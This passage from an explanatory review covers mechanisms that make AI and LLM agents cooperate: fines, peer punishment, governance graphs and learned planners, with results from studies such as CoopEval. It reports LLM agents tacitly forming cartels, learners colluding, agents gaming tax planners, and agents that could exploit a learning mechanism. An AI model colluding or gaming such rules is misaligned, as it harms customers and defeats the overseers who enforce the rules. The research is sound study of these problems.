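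Wrongful fines weaken the deterrent because an agent that may be fined anyway has less to lose by defecting. Suppose defecting gains an agent 1, and the monitor fines defectors with probability *p* = 0.5 and cooperators with probability *q* = 0.1. The fine must then exceed 2.5 to deter defection, compared with 2 if cooperators were never fined. If the monitor accuses cooperators as often as defectors, no fine can deter defection.

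With a fine of about 2.5, honest agents lose 0.25 per round on average and keep 1.75. They still want to take part if the alternative is mutual defection, which earns them 1. With a fine above 10, they would lose more than 1 per round and leave, so the platform has to set the fine between 2.5 and 10. This range disappears once *q* reaches half of *p*, because honest agents then lose everything they gain from cooperating to any fine that deters defection.

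These figures apply if the platform keeps the fines. If each fine goes to the partner instead, wrongful fines cancel out on average, but agents can profit from false accusations.

To save money, the platform could monitor only half of the rounds, which would halve both *p* and *q* and double the necessary fine to 5. Honest agents would still lose 0.25 per round on average, since they would pay twice as much half as often. A more accurate monitor would reduce their loss. With every round monitored, if *q* fell to 0.05 while *p* stayed at 0.5, a fine of just over 2.2 would be enough, and honest agents would lose 0.11 per round.

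The platform may not know how much an agent gains by defecting. Polinsky and Shavell show that when offenders are always caught, the best fine equals the harm they cause, because people then commit only acts that gain them more than others lose. In the cap game, the partner loses 2 from a defection and the defector gains 1, so a fine of 2 deters it. With the monitor that makes mistakes, (*p* − *q*) × *F* must equal 2, so the fine *F* must be 5, and honest agents lose an average of 0.5 per round to mistaken fines.

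### Punishment by other agents

A platform can avoid the cost of monitoring by leaving punishment to the agents. Polinsky and Shavell note that private enforcement suits cases such as breach of contract, where the victim already knows who is responsible. But punishing takes effort or money, and in a group each victim would rather someone else did it.

If one of the three players in the public goods game free-rides, it gains 0.5 and each contributor loses 0.5. One contributor could pay 0.3 to fine the free-rider 0.6, more than the free-rider gained. If the free-rider contributes in the next round, each contributor gains 0.5, even though only one of them paid for the fine. Each contributor therefore prefers to wait for the other to pay, and if both wait, the free-rider goes unpunished. This second-order free-riding also undermines image scoring.

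*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) models the same problem in a population. Punishers contribute to the pot and pay a cost to impose a larger fine on every defector in their group. Ordinary cooperators only contribute, so they earn more than punishers whenever there is a defector to punish. Selection then favours ordinary cooperators over punishers, and once punishers are rare, defection becomes profitable again.

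*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM agents would bear the cost of sanctioning each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose to join a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group had another 20 tokens for rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each one spent on punishment took away 3. An agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

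Agents saw what everyone had done in the last five rounds, but the agents' labels changed every round, so they could not build reputations. The prompts gave them no explicit goal.

Punishment could barely make free-riding unprofitable in this game. When all seven agents share a pot and the others contribute fully, an agent that contributes nothing gains 15.4 tokens. If each of the other six spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18. If one of them doesn't punish, the free-rider loses only 15 and still profits, unless another agent spends more.

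| Model | Type | Contribution (out of 20) | Chose sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | ordinary | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | ordinary | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
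| o3-mini, medium effort | reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Ordinary models contributed 69% to 94% of their tokens, and reasoning models contributed 27% to 63%. In the human experiment on which this one is based, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and gave 1.66 punishments per reward, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished.

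Rewards move tokens between agents, but every token spent on punishment destroys four in total. Without punishment, o3-mini at high effort would have earned 47.5 tokens per round from its contributions. It earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o contributed only slightly more than o3-mini but hardly punished, and earned the most of any model.

The comparison does not establish that reasoning causes free-riding. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort. However, the high-effort o3-mini result and the o1-preview result each come from a single run.

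It is also unclear whether the threat of punishment sustained cooperation. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cut the effect of a punishment token from 3 to 1, Llama contributed 18.8 tokens, about the same as before. Punishment drove one o1-mini agent out of the sanctioning group. The agent had joined in the first round and contributed 10 tokens, but the other members punished it so heavily that it ended with about −11. In the next round, it moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing. If a platform lets agents opt out of punishment, those that most need deterring may leave.

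Another experiment suggests that LLM agents punish the wrong targets. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) added a punishment stage to a public goods game and found that contributions fell slightly. Agents that contributed more received more punishment. People sometimes punish cooperators too, often in retaliation, but the LLM agents showed almost no tendency to retaliate. A program extracted the size of each punishment from free text, which makes these results less certain.

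Some models may punish without weighing the cost. *Outraged AI* (2025) had models observe how one player treated another and decide whether to pay to punish unfairness that did not affect them. It concludes that the models put emotion ahead of cost. Such agents would be less prone to second-order free-riding, but their punishment could also waste more than it saves, as o3-mini's did.

### An outside authority

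An authority with a fixed duty to punish avoids the second-order problem because no agent has to volunteer to punish others. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tests both peer sanctions and an outside authority in a simulated marketplace.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for such an authority, called a governance graph. It is a public set of rules that defines who may act, what the authority can observe, which actions it penalizes and how it records evidence. The paper argues that training and prompts may fail under pressure, and that agents which behave well alone can still drift into collusion when they interact. The graph is meant to make compliance each agent's best choice, whatever its goals.

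*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tests the idea in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two LLM agents each run a firm that can make two products. If each firm concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival, both can charge more. Either firm could then gain by producing more of its rival's product. Here the cooperating agents form a cartel, and the aim is to break it. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that LLM agents divide a market like this without communicating or being told to collude.

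Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a written ban on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, but nobody enforced it. In the third, a governance graph imposed penalties through two programs:

- The Oracle looks for suspicious patterns in the public market data, such as firms changing output in step, a single firm dominating a product, or a firm specialising in one product.
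- The Controller moves a firm from good standing to a warning, then to fines, and finally to suspension from the market. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms can return to good standing by diversifying their production.

Their condition for deterrence is the basic one for any mechanism, that the expected fine must at least equal the extra profit from collusion. Suppose collusion raises a firm's profit by 25%. A 35% fine then removes the gain if the authority catches at least 57% of collusive rounds, and a 100% fine removes it if the authority catches at least 20%. This calculation leaves out wrongful fines, which the researchers tried to keep rare by setting the Oracle's thresholds high.

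Each condition had 90 runs using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each model paired with itself and with the others. The collusion rating ranged from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) and was based on how the firms' specialisation and market shares compared with those expected under competition.

| | Profit goal only | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
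| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Some collusion continued under the graph, and the authority issued 427 fines, 303 warnings and 12 suspensions across the 90 runs.

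These results are strong evidence that enforcement changed how the firms divided the market, but weaker evidence that customers benefited. The Oracle penalised specialisation and concentration, and the collusion rating measures the same two things. A pair of firms could have avoided both by making equal amounts of each product while still keeping total output low. The drop in profit doesn't show that customers benefited either, since it partly reflects the fines.

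It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the fines. Agents under the governance graph received a notice every round with their status and advice to diversify, while agents under the written ban received no notices. A condition with notices but no fines would separate the two effects.

### The same tools can sustain a cartel

Each member of a cartel gains by breaking the agreement, as in any other social dilemma, so the mechanisms that make defection unprofitable can also sustain a cartel. Repeated play lets members punish a price cut, and a public record of output lets them identify who to punish. A contract could require members to pay if they undercut the rest.

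Learning agents can find such a strategy without a designer's help. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) studied Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent estimates each action's long-run payoff, given both players' last moves, and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. It plays against a copy of itself that uses the same estimates.

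The two copies start out always defecting. Mutual defection gives low rewards, so the estimated value of defecting falls. If the initial estimates for cooperating are optimistic enough, the copies try cooperating and eventually settle on Pavlov, the strategy of cooperating after both players made the same move and defecting otherwise. Bertrand and colleagues proved this for a range of starting estimates and found similar behaviour in learners that use neural networks.

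Pavlov punishes a defection for only one round, so the gain from defecting must be smaller for Pavlov to deter it than for grim trigger to. In the cap game, a defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in the next round, which does not deter an agent that values later payoffs even slightly less than current ones. If a lone defector earned 2.5 instead of 3, Pavlov would deter any agent that values the next round more than half as much as the current one.

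The proof assumes identical copies with shared estimates, so it does not show that rival firms' separately trained algorithms would collude. However, Bertrand and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised profit margins only when several competitors used them. They call any strategy other than constant defection "collusive", so the label would also cover two agents that keep swapping caps.

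A cartel is harder to detect than a broken deal, because customers who overpay may not know the cartel exists. Firms may also specialise for honest reasons, such as lower production costs, which raises the risk of wrongful fines. An agent could also spend part of its gains to avoid detection.

### Who should pay the fine

A fine works only if someone can pay it and has a reason to care. If a monitor catches half of defectors and wrongly accuses a tenth of cooperators, the fine must exceed 2.5 to deter an agent that gains 1 by defecting. If the agent has only 2 to lose, defecting raises its expected fine by just 0.8, so defection is still profitable. Rare but large fines make this problem worse.

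*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Shavell (2005) shows that such parties engage in harmful activities too often and take too little care, and considers minimum asset requirements as a remedy. Escrow deposits serve the same purpose on a platform, but they also exclude honest agents whose owners cannot afford them.

An agent without money can be suspended instead of fined. Suppose a suspended agent keeps its own cap, worth 1 per round, while the others go on trading. With the same monitor, a three-round suspension is too short, because an agent that always defects against cooperators averages 1.80 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 1.77. A four-round suspension is long enough, because the defector then averages 1.67 and the cooperator 1.71. Honest agents lose slightly more under this suspension than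 under the smallest effective fine, and the lost trades benefit nobody.

An LLM agent usually owns nothing and spends its user's money. A fine can still influence its decisions if its goal depends on that money. In the Cournot experiment, the prompts told the agents to maximise their firm's long-run profit, which a fine reduced. An agent whose only instruction is to finish a task by noon may have no reason to avoid a fine.

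Codreanu (2026) points out in *Cooperation After the Algorithm* that an AI system cannot face professional discipline or legal liability, so its users and their institutions bear the consequences of its errors. In one US court case, for example, a lawyer relied on a language model's fabricated output. Codreanu argues that the organisations that deploy AI systems should carry more of this liability, and recommends audit trails and clearly assigned responsibility.

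Employment law offers a precedent, because it often makes employers liable for harm that their employees cause at work but cannot pay for. An owner who has to pay an agent's fines has a reason to choose a model that keeps its agreements and to give it suitable instructions. If the tendency to defect comes from training, the developer is better placed to correct it but may know nothing about the deal. Whether the owner or the developer pays, the platform must be able to trace each agent to that party, or an owner could abandon a fined agent and start another.

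## Incentives set by a learning algorithm

To set a fine, a designer has to know how much agents gain by defecting. That is easy in the cap game, but on a platform where agents take thousands of different actions over many months, nobody may know which actions harm others, let alone how much an agent gains from each one. The designer can then use a planner, a program that learns which rewards and fines to apply by observing how agents respond. The agents are learning too, so the behaviour the planner is trying to influence keeps changing.

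### The two-level problem

Learning the incentives is an optimisation problem with two levels. On the lower level, each agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its own payoff, including whatever the planner adds or subtracts. On the upper level, the planner adjusts these incentives to increase social welfare minus the cost of the incentives.

Social welfare here counts only the payoffs of the original game, so a reward raises it only by changing what the agents learn and therefore what they do next. A planner that repeated whatever had coincided with high welfare would miss this delayed effect. The planner in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) instead predicts how each agent's next learning step will change its behaviour under the current incentives, then adjusts the incentives to improve welfare after that step.

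Let *θᵢ* be the parameter that controls agent *i*'s behaviour, *Vᵢ* its expected payoff in the original game and *Pᵢ* the incentives it expects from the planner. Each agent takes a small step of size *η* in the direction that increases its total payoff:

Δ*θᵢ* = *η* × ∂(*Vᵢ* + *Pᵢ*)/∂*θᵢ*.

The planner has its own parameter *φ*, which sets the incentives. Write *W* for social welfare, *C* for the cost of the incentives and *α* for the weight the planner puts on that cost. The planner maximises *W*(*θ* + Δ*θ*) − *αC*, so it changes *φ* by

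Δ*φ* = *η*ₚ × [Σᵢ (∂Δ*θᵢ*/∂*φ*) × (∂*W*/∂*θᵢ*) − *α* × ∂*C*/∂*φ*],

where *η*ₚ is the size of the planner's step. The first factor in the sum is how much a change in the incentives alters an agent's next step, and the second is how much that step affects welfare.

Suppose Bill and Rose each hand over their cap half the time, and the planner pays 0.5 for each cap handed over. Handing over a cap lowers an agent's own payoff by 1, which is more than the payment, so both agents learn to cooperate less. With a step size of 0.1, each agent's probability of cooperating falls by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. If the planner paid 0.6, the probability would fall by 0.04.

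Each cap handed over adds 1 to social welfare, so the higher payment improves welfare in the next round by 0.01 per agent, or 0.02 in total. The higher payment costs the planner an extra 0.1, because the agents hand over one cap per round on average. The planner therefore raises the payment if *α* is below 0.2. Further steps take the payment above 1, after which the agents learn to cooperate.

Rewards for cooperation become expensive once cooperation is common, because the planner has to pay them in almost every round. A fine for defecting has the same effect on the agents' learning, but the planner rarely has to impose it when most agents cooperate. The planner therefore spends the least by rewarding cooperation until it becomes common, then switching to fines for defection.

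### After the planner stops

The planner that Baumann and colleagues trained learned this policy by itself. They tested it on pairs of simple learners that initially cooperated a quarter of the time. One of the three games was Stag Hunt, in which nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, but an agent that cooperates alone does worse than it would if both defected. The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation after 4,000 rounds without a planner, after 4,000 rounds with one, and after another 4,000 rounds with the planner turned off.

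| Game | No planner | With planner | After the planner stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the incentives the planner handed out shrank towards zero as defection became rare, yet cooperation collapsed without the planner. The agents still needed the threat of a fine, even though the planner seldom imposed one. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the agents only needed help to reach it.

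A temporary planner might therefore be useful alongside repeated play or reputation, where a short-lived subsidy could move agents to a cooperative equilibrium.

### Agents that learn to pay each other

If a platform has no central planner, the agents can learn to set incentives for each other. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent an incentive function, a learned rule for how much to pay the others for what they do. Each agent uses it to increase its own payoff, not social welfare. The agents play once, update their behaviour in response to the payments they received, and play again. Each agent then adjusts its incentive function according to its own payoff in the second game, minus a cost for the payments it made.

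One test was a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever, losing 1. Ordinary reinforcement learners ended with negative total payoffs. Learners that could also pay each other as one of their normal actions succeeded in some runs and failed in others, because a payment brings no benefit to the payer until the recipient has learned from it, often many games later. With incentive functions, one agent learned to pull the lever, the other learned to pay for it, and their total payoff approached the maximum of 9.

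In a version of the river-cleaning problem that researchers later used to test contracts, the agents also divided the work, with one cleaning the river while the other picked apples and paid the cleaner. At first, the apple picker paid much more for successful cleaning than for attempts that missed the waste. Late in training it paid for misses too, probably because the cleaner no longer missed and the apple picker had forgotten to treat misses differently. A learned incentive can thus decay when agents behave well, because the planner or payer stops seeing the behaviour the incentive is meant to discourage.

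Yang and colleagues found that two agents with incentive functions learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But when such an agent played an ordinary learner, it paid its partner to cooperate and defected itself. Unilateral promises fail for the same reason in Jackson and Wilkie's model. Recipients in Yang and colleagues' system cannot refuse a payment. Stopping agents from using incentives to exploit others remains an open problem.

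### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) applies two-level learning to income tax. In its simulated economy, agents with different skills gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. The planner sets tax rates at the start of each simulated year and divides the revenue equally among the agents, so it needs no outside money. The planner faces the same learning problem as in a prisoner's dilemma, although the conflict in taxation is between equality and the incentive to work.

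They compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of income and how strongly income responds to taxes. In a one-step economy that satisfies the formula's assumptions, the planner learned almost the same rates. In the longer simulation, it outperformed the formula on both of their measures of welfare.

| Improvement over the Saez formula | 4 agents | 10 agents |
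|---|---|---|
| Average utility, with more weight on low earners | 8% | 2% |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The comparison was reasonably fair to the formula, because Zheng and colleagues searched for the assumption about income responses that made it perform best. The formula scored lower partly because it treats agents as independent. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder also reduced poorer agents' incomes, because the builder bought fewer materials from them.

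High-earning agents also learned to game the tax by moving income between years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. The planner still achieved higher welfare than the formula because it learned while the agents were doing this.

### Language models as designers

A language model can propose a rule without any special training. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama 3.1 8B both as the planner and as 100 workers with different skills and personalities. The planner reads a record of past tax rates and the welfare that followed, then proposes new rates. Welfare under its best tax schedule was 93% higher than under US federal rates.

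A tuned Saez tax schedule raised welfare by 114%, more than the planner did, although the paper's abstract describes the planner as improving on Saez taxes. The search for that schedule started from the planner's solution, so the language model may have helped by finding a good starting point.

Language models can also write rules that people can inspect, whereas incentives set by a neural network are difficult to inspect. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2025), a model writes auction rules as short programs and revises those that score best. A model can easily write a rule that rewards lying, so fixed code corrects every program before scoring. For example, a rule can remove the reason to lie only if a winning bidder would still win after raising its bid. When a program breaks this condition, the correction raises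 the price the winner must meet, which may reduce the seller's revenue.

This method rediscovered several auctions that economists had designed by hand. A similar correction for social dilemmas could raise every proposed fine above the gain from defecting, but only if someone knows that gain or can estimate it reliably.

Many rules for AI agents are written in ordinary language and cover open-ended tasks, which may have no payoff table to optimise. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) proposes using feedback from language models to improve the text of such rules, taking into account how agents might attack the rules.

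Other systems let the designer change the information agents have instead of their rewards. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), one AI model acts as a researcher and chooses the prompts, feedback and tools for a second model, which writes strategies for agents in social dilemmas. The second model is instructed to maximise each agent's own reward, while the researcher model is scored on the group's welfare. The researcher model learned to provide different information for different welfare objectives.

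In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025), the designer can add statements to players' prompts and change how many rounds of messages the players exchange. Neither change affects the payoffs, so defection remains dominant in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Both approaches are better suited to a company that runs all the agents than to a platform that cannot edit other owners' prompts.

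A designer can also test a rule before imposing it. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model set tax and pension policy more successfully when it first tried its proposals in a simulated economy. This held with and without an epidemic. The benefit depends on how closely the simulated agents resemble the real ones.

### Unstable learning and strategic agents

If the planner and the agents learn at similar speeds, the planner's incentives always suit the agents' past behaviour. In their review of the field, *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) compare this to two pedestrians who collide because they step aside in the same direction. In the AI Economist, welfare fluctuated early in training, and the planner failed to improve if it started learning too soon. Zheng and colleagues therefore exposed the agents to random taxes first, so that they could respond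 sensibly to almost any rate before the planner began to learn.

Changing incentives less often also helps. When Karten and colleagues let the planner change taxes every 8 steps, it reached 62% of the best welfare, compared with 90% when it changed them every 128 steps. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) models a planner that fixes incentives for a whole season, during which the agents settle into an equilibrium, and then revises the incentives after observing the agents' behaviour imperfectly.

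Even agents that have settled can be unpredictable when several responses are equally good for them. In the cap game, a payment of exactly 1 leaves an agent indifferent between cooperating and defecting. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops a method for choosing incentives in such cases.

Even if the planner waits, agents that understand how it learns could exploit it. In the cap-game example, the planner keeps raising its payment while the agents refuse to cooperate. Simple learners take the current payment as given, but an LLM agent could hold out for a larger one. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants may try to influence a mechanism if they know it learns from their behaviour. Helou cites results showing that, without some restriction on how agents respond, a planner's total losses can grow in proportion to time.

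### The wrong measure or the wrong population

A planner improves only the measure its designer chooses. In the AI Economist, the Saez tax always beat the US federal tax on the utility measure but often lost to it on equality multiplied by productivity. A planner that maximised firms' combined profits would sustain a cartel.

Agents that control the planner may also change its objective. Karten and colleagues let workers elect a new planner each year. In a society of three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

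A related problem arises when agents can respond in ways the simulation leaves out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's results depend on agents having no options beyond those in its model. For example, the simulated agents could shift their income between years but could not hide it.

Incentives that work for one population may fail for another. Zheng and colleagues found that tax schedules differed almost four times as much between economies as between repeated runs in the same economy. LLM agents also vary widely in how they respond to payoffs. A planner trained on agents like Grok 4.20, which contributed even when contributing was pointless, would learn that payments are unnecessary and would be unprepared for agents that free-ride.

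Populations also change in response to the incentives. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the harder a system exploits patterns in past behaviour, the faster others adapt and make those patterns obsolete.

Some learned rules do transfer. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a planner that learned to divide the pot in a public goods game by training with simulated players that imitated people. New groups of human players preferred its rule to several designed by researchers. But the simulated players were modelled on people who had played under other rules, so they might not respond to a new rule as people would. A later project reduced this problem by alternating between training the planner and collecting new human data.

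### What the incentives cost

A permanent reward for cooperation can cost more than the cooperation is worth. In the cap game, a planner must pay each agent slightly more than 1 to make cooperation worthwhile, so it spends more than 2 per round once both cooperate. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises social welfare by only 2. The planner can avoid this expense by using fines instead of rewards.

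Incentives are larger when the planner has poor information about their effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, the incentives set by Baumann and colleagues' planner averaged 0.77 per round when it calculated their effects exactly. When it had to estimate these effects from play, the incentives averaged 3.31, and mutual cooperation fell from 98.7% to 61.3%. In that game, the pair gains only 4 per round in total by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

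A planner needs no outside money if it only moves payoffs between agents. Baumann and colleagues found that this restriction reduced mutual cooperation to 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and to 69.2% in Stag Hunt, where results varied greatly between runs. It made almost no difference in Chicken. This is probably because a planner limited to transfers can make a lone defector compensate its victim, but cannot reward both agents for cooperating or fine both for defecting.

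## Experiments that compare the mechanisms

Separate experiments show that contracts, mediators, reputation and learned incentives can each raise cooperation, but not which works best, because each experiment used its own game and agents. LLM agents make a fairer comparison possible because the same model can read a description of any mechanism and play under it, whereas researchers have to train a reinforcement learner for each mechanism.

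### How CoopEval works

Tewolde and colleagues presented the first comparison of this kind, *CoopEval*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They kept six models and four social dilemmas fixed and changed only the mechanism. Two of the dilemmas are the cap game and the three-player public goods game. In the other two, an agent has to think further ahead to see why cooperation fails:

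- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, both earn the lower price, plus 2 for the cheaper seller and minus 2 for the dearer one. From any shared price above 2, a seller gains by going one lower, so rational sellers end at 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with a second, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each earns 10 if the first invests and the second shares. If the second keeps the returns, it earns 20 and the first earns nothing. A first player that foresees this does not invest, and each ends with 4.

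The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model played every combination of partners, including copies of itself, three times under every mechanism except reputation, where partners rotate. This produced more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own total points and gave the actions neutral labels to make famous games harder for the models to recognise.

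Tewolde and colleagues had the agents design the mediators and contracts. Each agent proposed one, then marked all the proposals it approved of, and the proposal with the most approvals went forward. The agents then decided whether to delegate to that mediator or sign that contract. A contract took effect only if everyone signed, and the software then made the payments.

### What the theory predicts

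Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation require a high enough continuation probability. Reputation also requires records that cover the partners of an agent's earlier partners.

The proofs all build on grim trigger, in which agents revert to the original equilibrium after anyone departs from the preferred outcome. Their mediator and contract work like those for the cap game, extended to any number of players and actions.

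The theorem establishes that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the agents may not reach it, because universal defection is also an equilibrium under every mechanism. The proofs for repetition and reputation assume unlimited records, but the agents in the experiments saw only the last three rounds. For shortened records, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, an equilibrium that may depend on threats the agents would not carry out.

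### The scores

The table scales average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The "richer" records include the histories of a partner's earlier partners.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, richer records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
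| Reputation, simple records | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

Contracting's lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, and one agent that doesn't delegate can ruin the outcome for the whole group. If every model is equally likely to be chosen for each player, at least one of these two appears in 56% of pairs and 70% of groups of three. The contracts the agents wrote for this game were also better than the mediators they wrote. In 94% of cases, the proposed contract made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the other agents did.

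Contracts worked less well in the trust game, where most models' proposals made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time. The second player gains 10 points by keeping the returns, so a contract has to shift that player's payoffs in favor of cooperating by more than 10 points, far more than in the cap game. Repetition, which needs no proposal, scored highest in this game.

The averages also don't show how agents divided the gains, though a score above 1 is a sign of unequal division. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracting.

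In their written reasoning, the models most often justified their choices by citing their own payoff and what a rational partner would do. This suggests that they cooperated because the mechanism had changed their incentives, as its designers intended.

Tewolde suggests that some mechanisms may rank higher because they are easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With a record of past play, the agent has to work out what the record implies about future play and how to respond. But Tewolde warns that the scores are for particular implementations. Agents could vote on a mediator or a contract, but in the reputation experiments they had no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour. A reputation mechanism with an agreed norm might score much higher.

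### Why richer records did not help

Tewolde and colleagues suggest that reputation did worse than repeated play partly because a few uncooperative agents can do more damage when partners rotate. Two cooperative models in a fixed pair never meet an uncooperative one such as GPT-4o. When partners rotate, each may meet GPT-4o and defect in return, and its next partner will see that defection on its record. Later partners then have to judge correctly who was at fault.

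The score fell from 0.321 to 0.227 with richer records, even though they should make this judgement easier. Tewolde suggests that the extra information became clutter. Each entry in a partner's history included the history of the player that partner had met, which contained further histories. Under the reputation mechanisms, 58% of the models' written justifications mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism. Tewolde's explanation also fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that a longer memory often reduces cooperation in repeated games.

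The drop is less certain than the averages suggest. Almost two thirds of it comes from the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also ran both versions of the prisoner's dilemma under five combinations of record length and continuation probability, and the richer records did better in two of them. Showing two rounds instead of three raised payoffs in both versions, but so did showing four, so record length is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

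Results from Stag Hunt, which served as a check, point to a different difficulty. The models could evidently use a record to decide whether a partner was safe, but they did much worse when they also had to use it to punish defectors. In Stag Hunt, agents need only reassurance that their partner will cooperate. Average payoffs reached 4.96 out of 5 with simple records and 4.89 with richer ones, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism and 4.33 under contracting.

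### Selection among models

Owners may switch to whichever model earns the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this switching with replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps, starting from equal shares of the six models.

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

They could not run this test for reputation, because rotating partners leave no fixed match-ups from which to calculate each model's payoff.

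GPT-4o earned the least without a mechanism because it was the only model that regularly cooperated, and the others exploited it. It also earned the least under mediation and contracting, where it was the least reliable partner. It sometimes recognised the best action in its reasoning but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A model's success can also depend on having weaker partners. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest.

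These results are encouraging for a designer because selection pressure strengthens cooperation when a mechanism is in place, even though it destroys cooperation without one. But the simulation only changes the shares of six fixed models, so it doesn't test them against new strategies. In Nowak and Sigmund's model of reputation, cooperation broke down once random changes introduced such strategies. A near-perfect score after selection shows that the most successful of the six models cooperate with each other, but they may not be able to resist an agent trained specifically to exploit them.

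### A marketplace with defectors

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, a 2026 study by Eugene Ng Yi Sheng and Bingquan Shen, compares mechanisms in a richer setting. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents barter three goods over 200 rounds. Each agent can produce only one good. It loses 1 for each unit it produces and gains 3 for each unit it consumes of the other two goods, so an agent that makes two units and swaps them for one of each other good nets 4. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and delivering nothing. A fifth of all stored goods spoils each round, so agents cannot rely on a stockpile.

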